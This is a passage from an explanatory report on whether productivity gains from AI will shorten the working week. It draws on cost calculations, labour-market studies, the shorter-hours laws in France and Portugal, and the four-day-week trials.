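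Eight people working 40 hours cost $16,000 a week in wages. Ten people working 32 hours with no loss of pay cost $20,000, the same as before the employer adopted the model, so the staff get the whole gain as free time. Ten people working 32 hours at the old hourly wage cost $16,000, the same as eight working 40, but the employer pays the fixed costs of two more people. Suppose these costs, which depend on the number of staff and not on their hours, come to $400 a week per person.

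| Arrangement | Weekly pay each | Total wages | Fixed costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: ten people, 40 hours | $2,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| Eight people, 40 hours | $2,000 | $16,000 | $3,200 | $19,200 |
| Ten people, 32 hours, same weekly pay | $2,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| Ten people, 32 hours, same hourly pay | $1,600 | $16,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |

At the same hourly pay, keeping all ten workers costs $800 a week more than keeping eight. To close that gap, each worker would have to accept $47.50 an hour, or $1,520 a week, which is 24% less pay for 20% fewer hours. If weekly pay stayed the same, the gap would be $4,800 a week, or about $250,000 a year.

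The employer can also choose something in between. If one person retires and isn't replaced, the other nine can work about 35.5 hours on full pay, and the employer still saves $2,400 a week. An employer who struggles to recruit may think a shorter week is worth paying for, but the cheapest option in the table gives nobody any time off.

### What each extra person costs

Some fixed costs recur, such as a software licence or the health insurance that many American employers buy for each employee. Others come only once, such as advertising a job, interviewing applicants and training the new employee.

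Coordination takes time too. If everyone spends four hours a week on meetings and reading updates, however long their week is, eight people working 40 hours have 288 hours left for other work, while ten people working 32 hours have 280. The ten would have to work about 3% faster to make up the difference. They might manage it, since people are less tired in a shorter week.

In some jobs, people who work long hours earn more per hour. The economist Claudia Goldin showed in 2014 that this is common in law and finance, where clients want the person who already knows their case and two part-timers can't easily replace one full-timer. A lawyer who cuts her hours by a fifth may lose much more than a fifth of her pay. Pharmacists' pay is closer to proportional, because any pharmacist on duty can look up a customer's records and fill the prescription. AI could make more office jobs like pharmacy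 if a good summary lets a colleague take over a case on someone's day off. It could also make workers harder to replace, if one person runs several AI agents and nobody else knows what she has asked them to do.

One-off costs give employers a reason to keep the staff they have. The office has already paid to recruit and train ten people, and it would have to pay again if it dismissed two and later needed ten again. Dismissals can also lead to severance pay, lawsuits and fear among the remaining staff. An employer can avoid most of this by not replacing people who leave. If one person leaves each year, the office shrinks from ten to eight in two years without dismissing anybody, and the people it would otherwise have hired aren't there to ask for a 32-hour week instead of fewer jobs.

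Employers seem to expect to cut jobs as they adopt AI. AI News reports that executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over three years, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. If productivity here means output per hour, total hours would fall by about 0.6%, and job cuts would account for the whole fall, so the average working week would not get shorter. If it means output per employee, the forecast doesn't show whether the length of the week would change.

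### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence also shows employers hiring fewer people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

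Young workers in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than before, so the gap came from hiring. It was concentrated in occupations where, judging by how people use Anthropic's Claude, they mostly have AI do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Employers adjusted the number of workers but left base pay largely unchanged.

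Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the changes in employment. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap halves to nine points when they account for how many workers in each occupation went to college. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at the work they do. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and employment trends in exposed occupations already differed from those in less exposed ones before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

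The main rival explanation is the rise in interest rates. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes research finding that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, while interest rates were rising. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Later data support them, since the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the estimate.

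The Danish evidence makes AI look less important. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment had fallen in several exposed occupations, but it had fallen no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. At the upper limit of their estimates, AI adoption could explain about 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs, or less than a quarter.

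The Danish data are better evidence about causes than the American figures because they separate employers who had adopted AI from those who hadn't. But they end in December 2024, before agents became common and before the American gap reached its present size. The comparison would also miss employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and firms that lost business because their customers had started using AI.

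*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks what thousands of companies spent on AI and on online marketplaces for freelance work between 2021 and 2025, and finds that they were replacing labour with AI. A company that needs less freelance work can buy less of it without considering a shorter working week.

### Few signs in the national figures

Yale University's Budget Lab reported on 14 October 2026 that it had found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). American unemployment was 4.2% in September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 relative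 to older graduates or to young people without degrees. This held even when they included people who said they wanted a job but were not officially counted as unemployed.

These results are compatible with the payroll figures. Young people in the two most exposed fifths of occupations made up less than 6% of the ADP sample, so a 19% shortfall among them amounts to about 1% of all jobs. And if a graduate can't find work as a programmer and manages a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The national figures are good evidence against mass job losses by late 2026, but a problem confined to people starting office careers could easily go unnoticed in them.

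Some researchers have instead compared the number of white-collar jobs with an earlier trend. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth in 2005–19 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

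The size of the shortfall depends on which years set the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015–19 and found about 3 million missing jobs. He thought that even a generous reduction would leave 2 million, still more than the later estimate. Neither calculation separates AI from other causes, and the November researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

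The timing also suggests that AI didn't start the decline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and had fallen by 1.9% by February 2026. Employers can't have reacted to ChatGPT that quickly. But these industries kept increasing their output with fewer workers, so employers can evidently use a productivity gain, whatever its source, to produce more with a smaller staff.

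Some employers need more people when AI makes work more productive. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) used difference-in-differences on records from nearly all American employers. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure raised output by 7%. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and didn't change significantly where AI can do tasks alone.

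### Call centres

Call centres are a more specific case because chatbots answer routine questions well. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls between 2009 and the start of that run.

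In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office work continued to grow. A general slump in office hiring would have affected both, so AI is a more plausible cause here than it is for the 1.5 million missing jobs. But the comparison doesn't separate call centres that used AI from those that didn't, and companies may have moved customers to websites and apps for other reasons. The decline also may not have reached every country. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported earlier in 2026 that overseas call-centre employment was still growing fast.

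Even workers who keep their jobs may become less willing to ask for time off if they think their employer plans to cut staff. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the share of American workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later. By then, 60% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry because of AI.

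### Fewer hours per adult, the same working week

When employers cut jobs, statistics can show people working less even though nobody's week has become shorter. Average hours per adult are the share of adults with a job multiplied by workers' average hours. The table shows a town of 100 adults.

| | Adults with jobs | Hours per worker | Hours per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 40 | 24 |
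| After job cuts | 54 | 40 | 21.6 |
| After a shorter week | 60 | 36 | 21.6 |

Hours per adult fall by 10% in both cases, but with job cuts, all the extra free time goes to the six people who lost their wages.

Average hours per worker can mislead as well. Suppose 50 people in the town work 40 hours and ten work 20, an average of 36.7 hours. If the ten part-timers lose their jobs, the average rises to 40 without anyone working longer. To find out whether people have gained free time, researchers need to know how many people have jobs and how hours have changed for those who keep them. The ADP figures can't show this because they include only full-time workers. An employee who moved to part-time work would drop out of the sample just as if she had lost her job.

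### Is there a fixed amount of work to share?

Many economists object to work-sharing because they think it rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. The economist David Schloss named the idea in 1891.

Suppose productivity hasn't risen and a government limits the week to 32 hours to create jobs, which was also the hope behind France's 35-hour law. If customers kept buying as much, the office would still have 400 hours of work and would need 12.5 people instead of ten. But if everyone still earns $2,000 a week, an hour of work costs 25% more. If the office raises its prices by 25% and the elasticity of demand is 1, customers buy a fifth less. That leaves 320 hours of work, enough for only the original ten people, so the law creates no jobs. At an elasticity of 0.5, there would be work for about one more person.

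New staff may also lack the skills to take over the hours others give up. The economist Jennifer Hunt found in 1999 that the shorter weeks and higher hourly pay West German unions won from 1985 may have reduced employment.

The objection is much weaker when AI has already raised productivity by 25%. Ten people on 32 hours then produce the old output for the old wage bill, so the employer doesn't need to raise prices. Cutting hours to keep all ten jobs assumes only that this office has no more customers to serve, not that the whole economy has run out of work. A rival that keeps eight people can still undercut the office, but that is a problem of competition, not of the fallacy. The objection is also weak during a short slump, when lower wages or prices may do little to bring back orders for several months.

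People who predict that AI must leave millions permanently out of work can make the same mistake. If the office keeps eight people and lowers its prices, its customers have more money to spend elsewhere, and that spending can create jobs for the other two. But those jobs may pay less or take a long time to appear. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs in middle-income countries moved into better-paid work in areas such as software and technical support. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

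### Short-time work

Governments can make it cheaper for employers to cut hours than to cut jobs. Under Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, an employer whose orders fall can shorten the week and pay staff only for the hours they work. The state replaces 60% of the take-home pay they lose, or 67% if they have children.

Suppose the office has 400 hours of work a week and loses a fifth of its orders in a recession. Under short-time work, ignoring tax, each of the ten people earns $1,600 from the employer for 32 hours and receives $240 from the state. Each person's income is then $1,840, which is 8% less than before. The state pays $2,400 a week. It would pay the same if the employer dismissed two people and each received unemployment benefit worth 60% of their old wage, but those two would lose 40% of their income.

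About 1.4 million Germans were on short-time work at the peak in 2009, and about six million in April 2020. German output fell by more than 5% in 2009, yet unemployment hardly rose. Hunt and the economist Michael Burda argued in 2011 that short-time work was only part of the reason. Employers had hired cautiously before the recession, and many workers had saved up overtime that they could take as time off.

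Short-time work suits a recession better than a lasting change in technology. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found in a 2023 study that Italy's version reduced hours and saved jobs, but that when a firm's difficulties persisted, the subsidy kept people in unproductive firms and out of more productive ones. An office that needs fewer hours because of AI won't need those hours again when the economy recovers, and Kurzarbeit normally requires the loss of work to be temporary.

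A government could offer a similar subsidy for a few years to give people time to retire or find other jobs. The ten people would start on 32 hours. When one left, the other nine would go up to about 35.5, and when a second left, the remaining eight would be back on 40.

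## Shorter weeks by law, bargaining and company decision

An employer who shortens the week without cutting weekly pay pays more for every hour. If the week falls from H₀ hours to H₁, the cost of an hour rises by

H₀ / H₁ − 1.

*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven countries whose laws shortened the full-time week without changing pay. The table applies the formula to some of them and to a four-day week.

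| Change in the week | Example | Rise in hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 38 hours | Belgium, 2001 | 5.3% |
| 44 to 40 hours | Portugal, 1996 | 10% |
| 39 to 35 hours | France, 2000 | 11.4% |
| 45 to 40 hours | Chile, 2023 | 12.5% |
| 48 to 40 hours | Mexico, 2026 | 20% |
| 40 to 32 hours | A four-day week | 25% |

These increases apply to people who worked the full old week. Average costs rise less because some people already work shorter hours when such a law takes effect.

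When hours are cut but weekly pay is not, somebody has to cover the extra cost. Staff can produce more per hour, customers can pay higher prices, owners can accept lower profits, the state can pay a subsidy, or workers can forgo later pay rises. If wages would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, a pay freeze of just under four years would cover the cost of a cut from 39 hours to 35.

The time the insurance clerk saves with a language model already covers the cost of a 35-hour week at full pay. On a four-day, 32-hour week, she would settle 73 claims instead of 80, and each would cost her employer $13.67 in wages instead of $12.50, about 9% more. The saved time would cover a little over half the cost of moving to that schedule.

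### France's 35-hour week

A left-wing French government first planned a 35-hour week in 1981 and hoped to reach it by 1985. Talks between unions and employers stalled, and a law shortened the week only to 39 hours, according to *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*. In 1998 another left-wing government announced a 35-hour week at unchanged pay, hoping that employers would spread the work over more people.

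Firms with 20 or more workers had to adopt the 35-hour week in 2000, and smaller ones in 2002. They then had to pay 25% extra for every hour beyond 35. Managers and professionals, who held about a tenth of jobs, got more holidays, while other employees got shorter weeks or more holidays. The state also cut payroll taxes on low wages for firms that signed an agreement to reduce hours.

Carry and colleagues used the two starting dates for a difference-in-differences comparison. Firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 had to switch in 2000, while firms with 10 to 18 had two more years. Both groups could claim the tax cuts by switching early, so the requirement raised the share of larger firms on a 35-hour week by only about 35 percentage points relative to the smaller ones.

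The table shows the effect on the average larger firm by 2001, in figures that the economists presented in July 2026.

| | Whole reform | Shorter week without the tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | No change | −4% |
| Total hours worked | −6% | −9.5% |
| Output (value added) | −1% | −1.6% |

These averages include firms whose hours the requirement didn't change. At a firm that switched because of the law, output fell by about 3%.

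Output per hour rose by about 5% because hours fell much more than output. Part of that rise came from a shift to a more skilled workforce and from the extra equipment available per hour of labour when a firm cuts hours but keeps its machines and offices. Allowing for both, Carry and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, rose by about 2%. Fresher staff, better planning or a faster pace could have produced that gain.

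Existing full-time staff at the larger firms got 4% more per hour on average, as would be expected if about a third of the firms gave the full 11.4%. Taxpayers covered a large part of the cost. The tax cuts offset about 60% of the rise in firms' average hourly wage, and each job they saved cost the state 63% of a year's gross pay. Owners bore 30% of the lost output through lower profits, and lower-skilled workers bore the other 70% because firms spent less on their wages in total.

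Lower-skilled workers lost out even though the number of jobs held steady. At firms that switched because of the law, managers and professionals gained about 26 jobs for every 1,000 the firm had in 1997, and other employees lost about as many. The same economists report in *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (2026) that earnings fell for lower-skilled workers but not for higher-skilled ones. If an office used AI to shorten its week, the clerks who do most of the tedious work could lose their jobs while the managers got more time off.

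The estimated 4% loss of jobs without the tax cuts is the least certain of these results, because every firm that had to shorten its week could also claim the cuts. Carry and colleagues inferred it partly from firms with many full-timers and few low-paid staff, for which the law was expensive and the tax cuts were small. Employment fell by about 4% at the firms that best fitted this description, and the results for whole local labour markets are similar. But the data end in 2001, too soon to show how firms adapted over a decade.

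An earlier study, Estevão and Sá's *The 35-hour workweek in France* (2008), also found no gain in total employment. It compared employees of large and small firms and found that more people changed jobs, as firms shed workers who had become more expensive. It also used survey answers to see whether people liked the result. Women may have benefited from everyone moving to a shorter week together, but men did not. Estevão and Sá write that managers seem to have been worse off, possibly because of the paperwork.

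According to Particle.news' *France Reappraises Jospin's 35-Hour Workweek Legacy*, French official statisticians gave the reform more credit, attributing 300,000 to 400,000 jobs to it, and the government's budget office later estimated its cost at €11 billion to €13 billion a year. That works out to roughly €27,500 to €43,000 a year for each job, though the two estimates cover different years. The newer research suggests that the tax cuts, rather than work-sharing, kept employment up.

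### Portugal, and a law passed before the gain

Portugal cut its week from 44 hours to 40 without a tax cut for employers. The law forbade firms to lower monthly salaries, so hourly wages at the affected firms rose by 6%. *Firm level effects of reductions in working hours* (2024) finds that these firms cut employment by about 2% and total hours by 9%, while their sales fell by 4%. Sales per hour therefore rose by more than 5%, much like output per hour in France. In both countries, the rise in hourly output made up for only part of the cut in hours.

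Both laws raised hourly pay before productivity had risen. If AI had already raised French output per hour by 11.4%, employers could have moved to a 35-hour week with no subsidy and no loss of output. Some would still have preferred to cut staff, but the law would have put all their French competitors on the same hours.

However, a national law applies to every employer, including those that gain little from AI. A model that saves the insurance clerk five hours a week saves a barber almost no time. American workers as a whole reported saving about 52 minutes a week in mid-2026, so if a law took five hours off everyone's week, most of the money would still have to come from elsewhere. A government could instead shorten the week by an hour at a time as productivity rises.

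Mexico's 2026 reform cuts the week from 48 hours to 40, and the government planned to take off two hours a year between 2027 and 2030. Spain's parliament blocked a cut from 40 hours to 37.5 in September 2025. Carry and colleagues note that the Spanish proposal had no policy to offset employers' costs. In Brazil, where the constitution sets a limit of 44 hours, a proposal for a shorter week was still pending in late July 2026.

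### Agreements between unions and employers

A union can bargain for a shorter week that fits what one firm or industry can afford. In late 1993 Volkswagen had about 30,000 more German workers than it needed. It agreed with the union IG Metall to shorten the week from 36 hours to 28.8 rather than lay them off. Workers gave up about 15% of their yearly pay for 20% fewer hours, so each hour cost the company about 6% more. In 2006, under pressure to reduce its costs, Volkswagen got the union to accept a longer week again without a matching rise in pay.

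IG Metall's 2018 agreement for the German metal and electrical industries let full-time staff cut their week to 28 hours for up to two years, with less pay. Some shift workers, parents of young children and people caring for relatives could take eight days off a year instead of a new annual bonus. A similar agreement could work well for gains from AI, letting a clerk take her share as time off while a colleague with a mortgage takes his as money.

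Unions have started to cite AI when asking for shorter weeks. In August 2025 the Australian Council of Trade Unions called for a four-day week, partly so that workers would share in productivity gains from technology such as AI. But such demands may not lead to agreements, and many of the office workers who save the most time with AI have no union to bargain for them.

### The largest trial of a four-day week

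Most of the recent four-day weeks began with a decision by management. The sociologist Wen Fan and colleagues including Juliet Schor published the largest study of them in July 2025. It followed 2,896 people at 141 companies in Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Canada, Ireland and Britain. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, each company spent about eight weeks reorganising its work, for example by dropping unnecessary meetings, to maintain its output in 80% of the hours. Employees kept their full pay. They answered questions about their work and health two weeks before the change and six months after.

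Hours fell by an average of five a week, less than the planned fifth, according to Galaxus' *People with a four day week feel happier and more productive*. For somebody who had worked 40 hours, that raises hourly pay by about 14% instead of 25%. The insurance clerk's model also saves her five hours a week.

On the new schedule, employees' average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while it barely changed among 285 employees in a comparison group, according to Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* (2026). Job satisfaction rose, as did employees' ratings of their mental and physical health. Much of the improvement was associated with better sleep and greater confidence in doing the job well, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*.

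The companies volunteered through an organisation that promotes the four-day week, so their managers may have been unusually considerate or their finances unusually good. Employees also assessed themselves, and they had a reason to exaggerate if they thought a good result would let them keep the shorter week.

Fan and colleagues accept much of this, saying that their results probably overestimate the true effect and calling for randomised trials. But their comparison group makes it unlikely that the season or the economy explains the improvement in well-being. Well-being was also still high when they surveyed workers again 12 months after the start, so the benefit wasn't just the novelty of a free day.

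Neither reply removes the problem that the companies volunteered, because a reluctant employer might shorten the week without reorganising anything. The trial also changed the work and the hours together. The comparison group had neither change, so it can't show whether people slept better because they had Fridays off or because they had fewer pointless meetings. The study is good evidence that a planned four-day week makes people feel better at companies that want one, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a law imposed one on everybody.

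Other research has mostly found similar results. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* reviews studies of shorter hours at full pay. Seven of the 12 that measured general health or well-being found a significant improvement, as did nine of the 11 that measured mental health, at least on some measures. All 11 that looked at work–life balance found a benefit. None found significant harm, although one reported slightly worse health among blue-collar workers.

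### What happened to output in the trials

Fan and colleagues didn't analyse company-wide productivity, which is what employers most want to know. More than 90% of the companies kept the four-day week after the trial, and Fan takes this as a sign that they weren't worried about their profits. This is fairly persuasive, since managers could see their own accounts. But a company might accept slightly lower output because the schedule helps it recruit, and that advantage would shrink if all its rivals offered the same.

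Schawbel cites more impressive figures from an earlier trial with more than 900 workers at 33 businesses. Among those that supplied data, revenue rose 8% over the six months and was 38% higher than in the same period a year before. But growing businesses may be more willing to try a four-day week, and without similar businesses on five days for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the growth came from the schedule. Schawbel also reports that Microsoft's Japanese branch raised productivity by 40% with a four-day week. When it shortened the week, the branch also capped meetings at 30 minutes and five people, which it could have done on a five-day schedule.

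In the 33-business trial, 42% of employees said they would want a pay rise of 26% to 50% before going back to five days, and 13% said no amount would be enough. Going from four days to five means 25% more work, so a rise of 26% to 50% would put hourly pay somewhat above the four-day rate. It is easy to ask for a lot of money to give up something one already has, and the same employees might not have given up a fifth of their pay to get the day off.

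Not every company has kept the schedule. Safeguard Global dropped its compulsory four-day week after some employees worked longer from Monday to Thursday and burned out, and others secretly worked on Fridays, according to Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026). The company had not cut enough work to fit the shorter week. A clerk with 40 hours of claims to process would have the same problem unless a model or a colleague took over some of them.

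Shortening the week is also harder when customers expect an answer on Friday. In December 2026 the Australian health insurer Medibank extended its trial to about 900 staff, who get full pay for 80% of their hours if they maintain their full output. Hawkesbury Gazette's *Medibank expands four-day work week trial to about 900 staff* (2026) reports that the company is also testing shorter hours and a nine-day fortnight for frontline staff, because the service has to stay open. A nine-day fortnight of eight-hour days averages 36 hours a week and raises hourly pay by 11% if total pay is unchanged.

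Better evidence may be coming. Four4All, a project led by the University of Salford with €3.4 million of EU money, has data on about 390 small and medium-sized firms and 12,000 workers, according to Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?*. It will study failed experiments as well as firms that have kept shorter hours for years, which should help correct the bias towards successful volunteers.

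### Iceland

Between 2015 and 2019, Reykjavik's city council and Iceland's national government ran trials that mostly shortened a 40-hour week to 35 or 36 hours. Many people left earlier in the day or had a short Friday. Even so, people often describe Iceland as the country that adopted a four-day week. Fortune (2022), for example, wrote that 2,500 government employees had tried working four days and that 86% of the workforce now had shorter hours.

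The trials covered offices, nurseries, social services and a hospital. In 2021 Autonomy, the think tank behind the British forecast, and an Icelandic campaign group reported that staff felt less stressed and that services stayed as good or improved in most workplaces. This suggests that many public offices could save four or five hours a week without new technology, mainly by holding fewer meetings and organising shifts better. But the trials did not assign workplaces at random, and both groups campaign for shorter hours.

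The 86% figure includes people who had only gained the right to shorter hours, as Schawbel makes clear, and many of the reductions were small. Anthony Veal, an Australian leisure researcher, pointed out in 2021 that the agreements after the trials cut the week by just 35 minutes for many private-sector workers and 65 minutes for many public employees. A 35-minute cut from 40 hours raises hourly pay by about 1.5%, which an employer can cover with less than a year of ordinary productivity growth. Shift workers in public services got larger cuts, and some hospitals and other round-the-clock services had to hire more people.

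Iceland's unions turned an experiment with 2,500 people into agreements that covered most of the country, which the company trials haven't done. The cut of an hour a week is close to what AI was saving the average American worker in mid-2026, so many offices could already cover one that size with the time AI saves.

### Firms that say AI pays for Friday

A few companies have linked a shorter week directly to AI. In June 2025 Convictional, a small software company, moved to a four-day week without cutting pay. Its chief executive, Roger Kirkness, told staff to "look at Fridays like weekends", according to Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025). Slashdot's *Could AI Bring Us Four-Day Workweeks?* recounts Washington Post reporting on other companies, many largely remote, that say AI saves enough time to start or keep a four-day week.

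These cases show that an employer can choose to give workers saved time as time off. They don't show that AI made the shorter week possible, because companies in the earlier trials managed a four-day week by cutting meetings. A free Friday also doesn't prove that hours have fallen by a fifth, since four ten-hour days still make a 40-hour week. To show that AI made the time off possible, an employer would need to publish hours worked, pay, output and staff numbers from before and after the change.

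Small companies can probably shorten the working week most easily. The founder of a small software company can decide alone to use a productivity gain to reduce hours. Experts told Axios that larger companies are likely to have more trouble with such a big change, and that firms strongly prefer layoffs, which please investors.

Directors' impressions are weaker evidence still, because they don't measure anyone's hours. Ingham (2026) reports in *AI has cut daily working time* that 43% of British directors in a study by monday.com, which sells software for managing work, said AI had shortened the working day.

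### OpenAI's proposal for 32-hour pilots

In an April 2026 proposal quoted by NDTV, OpenAI asks governments to give employers and unions incentives to test a 32-hour week for a fixed period, with pay, output and service levels unchanged. If a pilot worked, the employer would turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid leave that staff could save up, or both.

Saved-up leave would suit an office that has to stay open on Fridays. Someone who works 46 weeks a year and banks eight hours in each could take just over nine extra weeks of holiday at the same yearly hours. The employer could arrange most of it for quiet months. But staff would need protection in case the company failed or dismissed them before they had used their leave.

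Maintaining output in a shorter week is hard. Even with her current model, the insurance clerk would have to work faster to settle her usual 80 claims in 32 hours, so a pilot could meet its output target while her work became more intense. A fair test would therefore measure her pace and any unpaid work at home as well as her output. It could also start at 35 hours, since the model already saves her enough time to settle 80 claims in that week without working faster, and go lower as the models improve.

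The incentive would have to be large. In the ten-person office where AI has raised productivity by 25%, a 32-hour week at full pay costs $4,800 a week more than keeping eight people on 40 hours. Closing that gap would take a subsidy of about $25,000 a year for each of the ten workers. An employer who already wanted to avoid dismissals or had trouble recruiting could need much less.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* presents shorter hours as one of three ways to give workers an "efficiency dividend", along with better benefits and higher pay. An employer could therefore follow the general idea by raising pension contributions and leaving the week at 40 hours.

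Critics have mostly attacked OpenAI's paper as a whole rather than the 32-hour week. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, the journalist Goldman (2026) quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, calling it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Leicht argued that such ideas need a hard political fight, which OpenAI could support with the money and skill it puts into lobbying. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, said that the ideas weren't wrong but that naming solutions is far from building the mechanisms to achieve them. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, said that the paper deserved to be taken seriously as a starting point, despite OpenAI's interest in the outcome.

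Feliz's criticism applies well to the four-day week. Governments have known for decades how to subsidise shorter hours, as Germany does in recessions and France did for its 35-hour week. The difficult decisions are how much to pay, for how long, and how to stop employers from taking the money and cutting jobs a year later.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced grants to 14 outside projects to develop and test policy ideas for an economy with advanced AI. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes the projects, doesn't mention a trial of a shorter week. The closest project is a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies of how the gains from AI are divided among workers, firms and regions in Europe. The 14 projects share $1 million in cash and up to another $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, and will report their results in 2027. If a year of 32-hour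 weeks cost $25,000 a person, the cash would pay for 40 people.

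## Whether the work that remains is less tedious

AI could make the working week better without making it shorter. If a language model takes over most of an insurance clerk's forms and she spends the time helping customers, she still works 40 hours, but fewer of them are tedious. This is a more modest benefit than a three-day weekend, but her employer can offer it without giving up any paid hours. Whether she benefits depends on which tasks the model takes over and what she does instead.

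### The same five hours, two different weeks

Suppose the clerk rates an hour of each task from 0 (she hates it) to 10 (she loves it). She gives forms and standard letters a 2, phone calls with customers a 7 and disputed claims an 8. She would give checking a model's work a 3. The example counts her meetings as part of the calls and disputes to keep the number of tasks to four.

In the good case, the model helps with forms and letters. As before, it cuts the time she spends on them by seven hours and adds two hours of instructing and checking. She spends the five hours saved on customers and disputes. In the bad case, the model drafts decisions on disputed claims. It again cuts seven hours of her work and adds two hours of checking, but her manager fills the five hours saved with more forms.

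| Task | Rating | Hours before AI | Hours in the good case | Hours in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms and letters | 2 | 16 | 9 | 21 |
| Phone calls | 7 | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| Disputed claims | 8 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Checking the model's work | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average rating of an hour** | | **5.3** | **6.0** | **4.3** |

The model saves the same amount of time in both cases, so a survey of time savings couldn't tell them apart.

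If the model handles the forms, almost any use of the spare time improves her week. She swaps seven hours rated 2 for two hours rated 3 and five spare hours, and she comes out ahead if she rates the spare hours above 1.6. If the model handles the disputes instead, the seven hours she gives up are rated 8, and she would have to rate the spare hours a perfect 10 to break even.

If the model handled the forms and she worked five fewer hours, her average hour would score 5.8, also better than before. So a shorter week can also be less tedious.

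The averages assume that she enjoys the sixth hour of disputes in a day as much as the first, which is doubtful.

### What workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs, then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

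The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. People explained 69% of the answers of 3 or higher by saying that automation would free time for high-value work, and 47% by saying that the task was repetitive. They were somewhat less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks averaged above 3.

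Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 American workers how pointless their tasks felt. When a task's pointlessness rating was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to hand it to AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Answers also varied within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs. Ghia and colleagues add that a task that feels pointless can still matter, for example because it keeps an organisation within the law.

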